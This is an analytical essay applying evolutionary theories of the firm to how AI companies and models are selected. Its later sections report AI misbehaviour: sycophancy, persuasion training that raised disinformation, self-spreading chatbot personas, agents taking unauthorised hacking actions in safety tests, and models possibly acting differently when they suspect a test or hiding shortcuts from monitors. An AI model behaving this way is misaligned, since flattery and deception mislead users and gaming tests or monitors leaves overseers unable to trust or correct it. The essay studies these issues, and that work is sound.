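Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in a 1953 essay on method. He wrote that the leaves on a tree grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, though leaves don't calculate. Similarly, he argued, a business gains resources and expands if it happens to act as a profit-maximiser would, while others lose resources. Economists may therefore assume that firms behave as if they maximised their expected returns. *Special Issue Introduction*, a survey of evolutionary theories of business strategy, points out that Alchian's claim was much milder. Alchian said only that the better of the existing firms survive, as the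 fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing.

If Alchian is right, an AI company can spend part of its profit on safety testing and survive, as long as it still makes some profit and its actual competitors are no better. If Friedman is right, competition will eventually eliminate that spending unless it pays for itself.

### Objections from Penrose and Winter

The economist Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's analogy in 1952. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she complained that it left out human motives, such as the wish for profit, which any theory of the firm has to include. She also thought it made the growth of big firms seem natural and diverted attention from ethics and public policy. She cited the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, who compared a large business to a prize rose that gardeners produce by sacrificing the buds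 around it.

Penrose's complaint about motives is partly unfair to Alchian, who had allowed for them, and an unwelcome political use does not show that a mechanism is false. Her better argument, in the same article, is that firms try to adapt their surroundings to themselves as well as adapting to their surroundings. A company that lobbies for a law, or persuades customers to want something new, helps set the conditions for its own survival, whereas the travellers in Alchian's story cannot move the petrol. Levallois adds that Penrose later became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics.

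Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, set out to test Friedman's argument, partly with simple models of an industry under selection. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that Friedman's conclusion turned out to depend on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, describes the project as an attempt to find when selection could favour maximisers at all.

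One such assumption is heredity, because selection can only spread conduct that persists. Friedman wrote that it made no difference whether habit or chance led a firm to act profitably. But a firm that acts profitably by chance this year will have more money next year and no particular tendency to act that way again.

Another is that profitable firms grow. Suppose a careless firm earns 15% a year on its capital, and a careful one of the same size earns 12% because it pays for more testing. If both reinvest everything, the careful firm's share of their combined capital falls from 50% to 43% in ten years. If the careless firm instead pays half its profits to shareholders, it grows by only 7.5% a year, and the careful firm's share rises to 60% because its owners were patient enough to keep reinvesting everything.

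### What firms inherit

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and the economist Richard Nelson argued that firms run largely on routines, which supply the missing heredity. Routines are regular ways of doing things, from making steel to deciding what to make. Nelson and Winter called them the skills of an organisation. Just as a skilled typist cannot fully explain how to type, nobody in a large firm knows everything the firm does. Its members remember their parts by performing them.

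A routine is also a truce between staff with conflicting interests. Over time they settle on terms everyone can accept, such as how much work is normal and who may overrule whom. Managers may reject an obvious improvement because colleagues would see it as an attack. If an AI company's safety team can delay a release, that power is one of these terms. It may last for years because nobody wants to reopen the argument, then collapse when a new executive reopens it.

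Nelson and Winter distinguished routines from official rules. For example, an organisation may routinely start work half an hour after its official opening time, and everybody plans accordingly. So a company's published safety policy is poor evidence of the routines its successors will inherit. If engineers habitually finish safety tests after the launch date, new recruits will learn to do the same.

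Copying a routine is difficult even with full cooperation. Nelson and Winter quote the scientist Michael Polanyi, who saw a new machine in Hungary fail for a year to make one flawless light bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. A firm that opens a second plant can send experienced people and check the copy against the original. A competitor usually has to guess, or hire those people away. Routines also change when a key employee leaves, since the replacement has to work out the job from whatever clues remain.

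Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, fit this into evolutionary theory by treating routines as what gets copied and the firm as the "interactor", whose dealings with the outside world determine which routines continue. Routines pass between firms when employees move, consultants advise several clients, or one firm imitates another. Sometimes a government or trade association requires every firm to adopt the same routine. A safety practice can therefore spread through an industry even if the company that invented it has stopped growing.

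AI companies pass on both models and routines, but models are much easier to copy. Anyone who has a model's weights can duplicate them exactly in minutes, while knowing how to find that model's faults may depend on twenty people who have worked together for years.

### Elster's demand for a mechanism

The philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) that a benefit explains a practice only if there is a causal path from the benefit back to the practice. He thought that explanations of practices by their benefits were usually incomplete. For example, someone might say that AI companies publish safety frameworks because these protect the industry from harsher laws. For that explanation to hold, if nobody intends or notices the protection, something else has to keep the practice going because of it.

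In the example, protection from harsh laws helps every AI company, including those that publish nothing. The protection gives no company an advantage over another, so selection for it cannot explain why companies publish frameworks. Large customers might instead refuse to buy from companies without one, or managers might publish one because they fear new laws, which is ordinary planning and requires no selection.

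Elster accepted that Friedman's argument has the right form because it explains how profitable rules of thumb spread. The firms that use them expand, take over others or attract imitators. But he added that bankruptcies and takeovers must happen quickly compared with changes in the business environment, or firms will be adapting to conditions that no longer exist. This condition is hard to meet in AI. If the product changes every few months and a badly run company takes five years to fail, many of the survivors will have succeeded under conditions that have since changed.

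Philip Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, calls the missing mechanism an empty black box, and partly defends explanations that don't supply a mechanism. A benefit may explain why a practice is resilient even if it played no part in the practice's history. Suppose a company tests its models for purely moral reasons, but customers' lawsuits would force it to start again if it stopped. The threat of lawsuits has never influenced anyone at the company, but it explains why the testing would survive a change of management. Without a threat like this, the testing would last only while the people in charge believed in it.

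### How strong market selection is

Competition does not quickly eliminate inefficient firms. If it did, the survivors in any one industry would be about equally efficient. But Syverson (2011), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reviewed measurements from narrowly defined American manufacturing industries and found large differences. A plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in its industry makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th percentile.

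Some of that gap may come from measurement error, and some from new plants that will soon close. But the gap also depends on how easily customers can switch suppliers. Ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so builders have to buy it nearby. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson found that where demand for concrete was dense and buyers had many plants within reach, plants were more productive on average and differed less in productivity. Inefficient plants could stay in business where buyers had little choice.

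Even then, the market selects only partly for efficiency. Most studies measure a plant's output by its sales revenue, which makes a plant that charges high prices look productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008) by studying eleven simple products, including bread, ice and concrete, that they could measure in physical units as well as dollars. More efficient plants tended to charge less. Both efficiency and strong demand made a plant less likely to close, but demand mattered more.

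A more efficient plant can be less profitable. For example, plant A might turn \$10 of inputs into 12 loaves that sell for \$1 each, while plant B turns \$10 of inputs into 9 loaves that sell for \$1.50 each. A is a third more efficient, but B takes in \$13.50 against A's \$12. If one of them has to close, it will probably be A. In Sober's terms, there is selection for profitability, and efficiency spreads only to the extent that it contributes to profit.

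This can help AI safety, because a company can afford a safety measure that raises the cost of producing each answer if customers will pay for it. It can also hurt safety, because a company with a famous name can survive with worse safety than its competitors, as plant B survives with worse baking.

Newer research suggests that selection among firms is modest and, in the United States, has weakened. Dosi, Moschella, Pugliese and Tamagni (2015), in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth*, found that in French, German, British and American manufacturing, improvements inside firms contributed more to productivity growth than the movement of business from worse firms to better ones. Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that American businesses' hiring responds less to their productivity than it did in the 1980s.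 More productive firms still tend to grow faster, but by a smaller margin.

These results make Friedman's version hard to accept as a general description of firms. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, which sell a service that many customers can replace in an afternoon. A customer that has built a model into its software, billing and staff training is more like a builder with only one concrete plant nearby. Nobody has measured whether more careful AI companies are more or less likely to survive.

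### Investors as selectors

Alchian's criterion, realised profit, fits the largest AI companies badly. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that OpenAI took in \$10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of \$10.9 billion. Its revenue covered 48% of its adjusted costs, which were about \$20.9 billion.

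A firm can do this only if it has savings or outside funding. Nelson and Winter wrote that a loss-making routine must eventually change or shrink, barring government bail-outs, "philanthropically inclined investors and similarly unlikely contingencies". Outside funding is common in AI, although most of those who supply it expect a profit later.

Such funding gives a company slack, the ability to spend on things its customers do not pay for. If a company with OpenAI's revenue and costs added a safety programme costing \$500 million a quarter, its costs would rise by 2.4% and its loss would grow from \$10.9 billion to \$11.4 billion. The same programme would wipe out the entire profit of a company with the same revenue and a 5% profit margin. On these figures, a heavily funded company that says it cannot afford more testing usually means it would rather spend the money on something else, such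 as computing power.

But a company under little pressure from customers can still be under pressure from investors, who also choose which companies survive. Suppose investors value a company at ten times its annual revenue. They may hardly notice \$500 million spent on testing. But if the tests delay a release and the company loses \$1 billion of annual revenue to a competitor, its value falls by \$10 billion, and it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same money. Investor funding therefore makes it easier for a company to adopt safety measures that cost money, such as hiring more testers, than measures that slow its growth, such as delaying a release.

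Competitors have investors' money too, and can use it to sell below cost, so a company that would have made a comfortable profit in a less competitive market may need outside funding just to keep its customers. Slack can also disappear quickly if investors lose confidence. Managers then have to find savings within months, and they may start by cutting whatever customers won't miss.

Unlike the millions of customers in a market, investors are few and able to plan. A handful of large funds could select with foresight, as a dog breeder does, by refusing to back companies that skip safety tests. They would give up any profits that less careful investors then made. These funds also compete for clients' money, so competition may select against careful funds, just as it may select against careful firms.

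### When the firm fails and the product continues

Character.AI let users talk to AI companions with invented personalities. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, October 2026) reports that the company was once worth more than \$1 billion and faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its service. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over \$32 million, subject to court approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) that the service would keep running and that users' data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

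This looks like strong selection against companies that make risky companions, but there has been much less selection against the products, since the platform remains in use. In Hodgson and Knudsen's terms, the interactor (the firm) has failed, but much of what it carried has survived. The lawsuits may have contributed to the company's failure, but the sequence of events does not prove that they did.

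A firm's failure could even make such a product easier to sustain. Investors who had put in \$1 billion and wanted a 10% return would need \$100 million a year in profit, while a buyer who paid \$32 million would need only \$3.2 million for the same return. A service that earned too little for its original investors may therefore be a good business for its new owner, so bankruptcy can remove a firm's debts and owners without ending the harmful behaviour.

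A bankruptcy sale can also separate a model from the people who knew how to keep it safe. The software transfers intact, but safety routines depend on staff who may leave before the sale. If the buyer hires nobody from the old safety team, it has to rediscover the model's faults. There is no evidence that this has happened at Character.AI, but the risk applies to any AI company that sells its models in a bankruptcy.

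The terms of the transfer therefore matter as much as the failure. Officials from 42 states objected to the sale of users' conversations (TechSpot, November 2026, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). Leaving out minors' accounts changes whom the product reaches, which the company's collapse alone would not have done. The case may also affect other companies. Investors who see a billion-dollar valuation shrink to \$32 million have a reason to ask the next companion company how it treats children. That would be selection through imitation and caution, without further bankruptcies.

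### When a firm's intentions change the outcome

A firm's good intentions change its own products for as long as it can afford to act on them. Their effect on what the public uses depends first on how easily other firms can replace it. Suppose a firm withdraws a harmful AI companion that has 1,000 users. If 900 of them move to an equally harmful competitor, the decision has helped at most 100 people and sent the other 900 to a less scrupulous firm. When many competitors sell nearly the same product, intentions mostly determine which firm survives.

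A firm's managers matter much more when competitors are slow to replace it. If a company is six months ahead of its competitors, it largely decides how the most capable AI in public use behaves during those six months. Careless managers have the same temporary influence as careful ones.

A firm's intentions can also outlast it, through the routes that Nelson and Winter described. If the careless firm in the opening example had copied the careful firm's new models, the share of systems that refuse dangerous shortcuts would have reached 90% regardless of which firm grew faster. Competitors are more likely to copy a safety method if it is cheap, its inventors publish it, and customers can see it working. A method that slows every release will spread less, even if it is more effective.

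Managers can also change the environment in which firms compete, as Penrose pointed out. A careful company can campaign for a rule that binds its competitors as well. If the rule passes, the company no longer loses customers by being careful. Careless companies can campaign against such rules, and whichever side succeeds, its managers' intentions affect every firm in the market, including those whose managers disagree with them.

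Selection among firms also works only after customers, investors or courts have seen results. That is tolerable when the harm is small and repeated, because the surviving firms learn from each failure. If one release could cause an irreversible catastrophe, bankrupting the company afterwards would be too late. A company that declined to release such a system would avert that risk, even if it lost its customers and closed, provided that nobody else released one.

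## What AI systems are being selected for now

Researchers have more evidence about sycophancy than about deception, cheating, attacks on other people's computers or any other harmful trait that could be spreading among AI systems. A sycophantic model agrees with its users too readily, praises them and encourages what they already want to do. Most studies of these harmful traits examine how training changes one model, or what users say they like. Few track which models gain users at the expense of others.

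### A flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages at which users' approval favoured the update.

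The first was training. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score a model's answers for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. At this stage, users' clicks helped change one model without any model replacing another.

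In the second stage, OpenAI selected between two versions. It gave the new one to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the new version because of the users' response. A small group of users therefore largely determined which version everyone else received.

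OpenAI published no figures from this trial, and the users may have liked the update for its fresher information or its better use of memory. So sycophancy was selected, but it is uncertain whether it was the trait being selected for. The advantage also lasted only a few days, because OpenAI's staff removed the model once they saw how it behaved in ordinary use, regardless of what the trial users had thought.

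OpenAI then changed how it chooses models to release. It began adding sycophancy to its pre-release tests and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, even if trial users approve of the model. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. That control lets users do some of the selecting, so its effect on sycophancy depends on what they choose.

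### What users reward

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Other members had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

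The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the endorsing model felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also said they were 13% more likely to return to the model. Across the three experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

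Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, because it brings users back despite the harm it does. Their experiments are evidence of a selection pressure, but they do not show selection, because each participant saw only one kind of response and reported whether they intended to use the model again, rather than choosing between models. The experiments also compared approving responses with disapproving ones, so the results could partly reflect a dislike of criticism. The researchers did not include a neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

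A later study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did let people choose. Its 500 participants talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which chatbot they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, rather than that it gave the best advice.

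Here users are selecting among chatbots on a very small scale. If the three chatbots had started with equal shares and everyone had acted on their choice, the sycophantic one's share would have risen from 33% to about 55% in one round. But people rarely compare three assistants side by side in ordinary life, and assistants differ in much more than their manner. A separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people suggests that the kind of chatbot users preferred can leave them less satisfied with their real social interactions. Participants assigned to the sycophantic chatbot rated that satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those assigned to the neutral one.

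Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a different conclusion about the market in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,500 participants to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

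Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although this difference could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that ordinary models may already be about as sycophantic as users like.

The studies are compatible if users prefer a moderate amount of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly sycophantic model with a very sycophantic one. This preference would make both blunt and fawning models rarer, and the average level of sycophancy would stabilize. The subject probably matters too, since someone in a quarrel may want support more than someone dividing up an investment.

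A stable level of sycophancy could still be harmful. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, and it made people less willing to apologise. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, however, advice from the ordinary chatbot moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann think users allowed for the bias and still learned something from the advice.

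Conlon and Schwardmann also came closest so far to testing whether AI companies are supplying more sycophancy. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and counted the supporting and opposing considerations in the answers. Every model gave more support than opposition, but models released since 2024 showed no upward trend. The estimated change was −0.24 percentage points a year, indistinguishable from zero.

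This is good evidence against a rapid rise in the sycophancy of new models. It is weaker evidence about selection, because the analysis weights every model equally, however many people use it. Selection could raise the sycophancy that people encounter even if no new model is more sycophantic than the last. Suppose there are only two models, and the user is supported by 60% of the considerations that the first model raises and 70% of those that the second raises. If each model has half the users, the average user gets 65% support. If the second model's share of users rises to 70%, the average user gets 67%, but the average across models is still 65%.

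### Ratings and use can favour different models

The choice of measure also affects which model a developer keeps. In the user study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants gave an objective persona an average score of 3.66 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. They also trusted the objective persona less than the unmodified model. But they talked to all the personas for about as long, averaging 3.57 exchanges per discussion with the objective one and 3.28 with the most sycophantic. A developer who kept the best-rated persona would reject the objective one, but a developer who looked only at conversation length would have no reason to. The discussions were short, however, and over several months people may abandon an assistant they respect less.

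Selecting for long conversations could favour other harmful traits. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a 2026 study of recorded conversations with chatbots, found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This correlation may arise because a chatbot's declaration of love keeps people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot are also likely to talk longer and to write romantic messages themselves. A developer would have to vary the chatbot's behaviour at random to find out whether romance prolongs conversations.

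### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model to win over an audience. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 different people, who each explained their reactions and picked the message they preferred.

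El and Zou compared two ways of training on these choices. The first, simpler method trained the model to write more like the winning messages, and the second also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table shows results for the second method. It pairs each gain with the harm from the same training run, whereas the paper's abstract sometimes combines gains and harms from different runs.

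| Task and harm | Model | Contests won against the original | Harmful messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
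| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The clearest deterioration is in Qwen's social media posts. About 49 of the 1,024 posts contained disinformation after training, up from about 17. In one post, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, but the figure in the source article was at least 78. In a sales pitch, it described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou report that harmful content increased even though they had told the models to be truthful.

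Other results are less clear. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Its social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but hardly more successful. So the experiment shows that training for popularity can make a model less honest, but not that the audience generally rewarded dishonesty. A direct test of whether audiences reward dishonesty would show people two pitches that are identical except for one false claim.

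El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions written by the original and trained versions of Llama. Participants preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the rate in the simulation. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, but not that false claims were the reason.

El and Zou used the messages that the simulated audience selected to train the model that wrote them. Although the models competed for customers, none gained copies at another's expense. The customers never received the products, so they could not discover that the watch case wasn't silicone, return it or leave a bad review. Where buyers can detect and punish false claims, the same kind of training could favour honesty.

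### What derivative models inherit

Laufer and colleagues traced 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. These models are a real population with recorded parents and offspring, and developers select among them by deciding which ones to build on. The study shows which recorded traits change as people adapt models, and most of the changes are in a consistent direction.

- **Licences** become more permissive. When a derivative's licence differs from its parent's, the change follows the same overall order in 84% of cases, from restrictive company licences to open ones such as Apache 2.0.
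- **Languages** become fewer, and English replaces others.
- **Documentation** shrinks. A derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have one with wording that suggests software wrote it automatically.
- **Tasks** tend to change from basic ones, such as filling in missing words, to translation and writing text, and then to classification.

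The change in licences matters for safety because some restrictive licences forbid harmful uses. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, bars sexually explicit chatbots and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. Many Gemma derivatives instead carry an Apache or MIT licence, which has neither rule, and this may breach the original terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement.

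These changes happen between a parent model and its child, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation and do not show selection among models. A developer who gives a Gemma derivative a permissive licence makes such licences more common, even if permissively licensed models have no more offspring than restricted ones. Software may also cause some changes, since fine-tuning tools often generate the documentation.

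Researchers could use the same records for a first test of selection, checking whether permissively licensed models have more derivatives than restricted ones of the same age, size and ability. The result might depend on whether they measure success by derivatives or downloads. The model with the most direct derivatives on the site is the image generator FLUX.1-dev. The most downloaded model detects explicit images, and platforms may use it to moderate content.

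Even a large difference in the number of descendants could be due to luck. A trait may be common because one early, popular model happened to have it. Biologists call this a founder effect. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses the same records to apply this idea to models that handle both images and text. To separate luck from selection, researchers would need to see the same trait succeed in many unrelated families.

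### Attachment to a model

Users can also keep a model in use after its developer decides to replace it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, in what became known as the Keep4o movement, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

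This was selection among models, since users' attachment gave GPT-4o about six more months in the product. But it doesn't show that they were attached to its sycophancy. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so they were defending a different version, and they may have valued the older model's style or been used to it. The protesters also weren't typical users. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants who did not know which model they were using were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use the newer GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. A small group that cares intensely can keep a model in use for a while, but OpenAI still decided when to withdraw GPT-4o.

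Users' attachment to a persona might also help it spread. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes a search of hundreds, and perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for signs of unusual relationships with chatbots. Lopez found personas that wrote about similar themes, especially spirals, and that persuaded their users to promote them and to "awaken" more like them. Users posted texts online that others could paste into their own chatbots. Lopez judged most of the cases parasitic, but added that many seemed harmless and that psychosis was uncommon.

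If Lopez is right, these personas come close to Hendrycks's idea of selfish behaviour. The information that spreads is the text that produces a persona, and it passes between users and even between different companies' models. A persona that urges its user to post this text could spread faster than one that doesn't. Users would be selecting which personas spread, and the personas wouldn't need any intention to reproduce.

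The evidence for this is weak. Lopez collected cases but did not measure how often such personas occur or how many copies each text produced. Lopez could also find only people who had posted about their chatbots. If one persona in a thousand urged its user to go public, and the other 999 users kept their conversations private, nearly every persona on Reddit would appear to be trying to spread.

The similarities between personas may not come from copying. Users of the same model who have similar conversations could independently get a persona that talks about spirals, just as many people who ask a chatbot for a joke get the same one. To show inheritance, a researcher would have to trace particular phrases from one user's post into another user's chatbot. To show selection, the researcher would then have to compare how often people copied texts that include a request to spread the persona with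 how often they copied similar texts without one.

A reader of Lopez's post suggested in a comment that users may instead be acting out of misguided altruism, spreading a persona because they believe it is sentient and in danger. Selection could still occur, since a text that inspires pity can spread for that reason. But "parasitic" would be a less obvious description unless the users are worse off. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. One possible prediction is that personas that depend on a particular user will be less harmful to their users than personas that can easily move to someone else. Lopez's cases cannot test this because they include no systematic measure of harm or spread.

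### Retraining after an incident

Developers also change models in response to harmful behaviour. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* (2026) quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The conditions were unusual because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safety filters, and had not told them to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

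After an incident like this, a developer can train its next version against the behaviour and repeat the test. If the new version attacked less, the change would have come from the developer, not from customers leaving a dangerous model for a safer one. The result would not show how much of the improvement came from training against attacks, because the versions also differ in other ways.

It also would not show how the new version behaves outside a test. According to Axios, the institute's researchers were not yet sure how far the agent in the July incident had believed that it was in a fictional scenario. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs that it treats as real and in none that it treats as tests. If the share of runs that it treats as tests rises from 20% to 80%, its measured attack rate falls from 8% to 2%, even though it would be just as dangerous in real use.

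Researchers could investigate this by comparing only the runs in which the models do not mention a test. That would help but not settle the question, because a model may suspect a test without writing that it does. Google found something similar when a model's written reasoning was accidentally penalized. The model mentioned its shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them. A better check would use tasks that models can't distinguish from real work.

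Developers can only retrain against behaviour they find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four other cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems. The models were running in tests that were supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet use and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This makes it less likely that Anthropic overlooked many similar attacks, although Claude could share some blind spots with the models it was reviewing.

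### Variation between models

Selection needs variation, and the July incident suggests that models differ in how readily they attack. The institute gave its challenge to several models, but Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. These counts do not show how large the difference is, because a model that runs more often has more chances to attack. If Mythos 5 had accounted for 90% of the runs, it would probably have taken about 17 of the 19 actions even if all the models behaved alike.

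Even a large difference would be evidence of variation and not of selection, because the counts don't show how many people use each model. Customers might abandon agents that break rules, or prefer them because they appear to finish more work.

Comparisons between models also depend on what the tests can detect. UK AISI's research on cheating counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. The institute uses an automated monitor to detect cheating and warns that it may miss some cases, so the institute's estimates of cheating are lower bounds. If a monitor catches crude cheating more easily than subtle cheating, a model that cheats subtly will seem more honest than it is.

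### Data that would show selection

The most direct evidence would combine each model's share of use with its score on a fixed test of the trait over the same period. If researchers measured cheating every three months and found that the models that cheated more kept gaining users, that would show selection of cheating, even if developers were making each new version more honest and the average rate of cheating was falling. Revenue and downloads would be imperfect substitutes for use, since a model can be popular because it is free, and one download may serve many people or none.

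Such a comparison would need many models. With five, the correlation between cheating and growth would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, while a correlation of about 0.2 would be enough with the 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested. But the evidence would be weaker than that from 102 independent models, because models from the same company are not independent and a few companies' models account for much of the use.

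Researchers would also have to rule out other reasons for growth. A model that cheats may gain users because it is cheap or fast, or because its developer has made it the default in a popular product. Comparing models with similar prices and abilities would help, but an experiment would be more convincing. A developer could randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant that differ only in sycophancy and record who is still using each version six months later. If more people stayed with the more sycophantic version, there would be selection for sycophancy in that market.

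AI companies already run short trials of this kind before they release a model. Their records could show how sycophantic or deceptive each candidate was, how users responded, and whether the company released it. The record of OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 update would lack a sycophancy score, because OpenAI was not yet measuring sycophancy when it decided to release the model.

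## Objecting to selection and denying that it occurs

Suppose a developer ran that experiment and more users stayed with the sycophantic version. The result would show selection for sycophancy in that market. It would not show whether the sycophancy is bad, which depends on what it does to people and on what matters in their lives, or whether anyone could change the outcome. Arguments about AI and evolution often mix up four questions:

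1. Does selection occur?
2. What does it favour?
3. Is that bad?
4. Can people change it?

Evidence can settle whether selection occurs, what it favours and whether people can change it. Deciding whether the result is bad also requires a value judgement. Doctors, for example, accept that selection makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics. They think this is bad and prescribe fewer antibiotics to slow it down, but they don't cite the deaths it causes as evidence that selection isn't happening.

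Writers on AI disagree about whether competition, rather than anyone's considered choice, largely determines which AI systems spread, and about whether that would be bad. Hendrycks believes it does and finds this unacceptable. Beff Jezos and bayeslord also believe it does, but they celebrate it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They are pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. Boudry and Friederich think competition does not largely determine which systems spread at present, because people control which ones reproduce, but they agree that AI evolving outside human control would be dangerous.

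| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition determines which AI spreads** | Beff Jezos and bayeslord | Hendrycks |
| **It does not** | No well-known holder | Boudry and Friederich |

Someone could consistently believe that engineers now decide which AI spreads and that better AI would spread in an open contest, though no one holds this position.

New evidence could move people between rows without changing their values. If Boudry and Friederich became convinced that people had lost control of AI's reproduction, they would join Hendrycks in the top row. The disagreement within that row is also partly about facts. Hendrycks expects competition to produce selfish AI, while Jezos and bayeslord expect it to produce intelligent and conscious AI.

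### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morality move without warning from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. He asked them to explain how the second kind could follow from the first, since it expresses something new.

Someone might argue that candid AI models are losing users, so developers ought to make models less candid. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as the claim that developers ought to make whatever keeps the most users. Few people would accept that premise once they saw it written down. The opposite argument, that people ought to interfere because selection favours deceptive AI, also needs the premises that deception does harm and that people ought to prevent that harm. Most people accept these premises, so hardly anyone states them.

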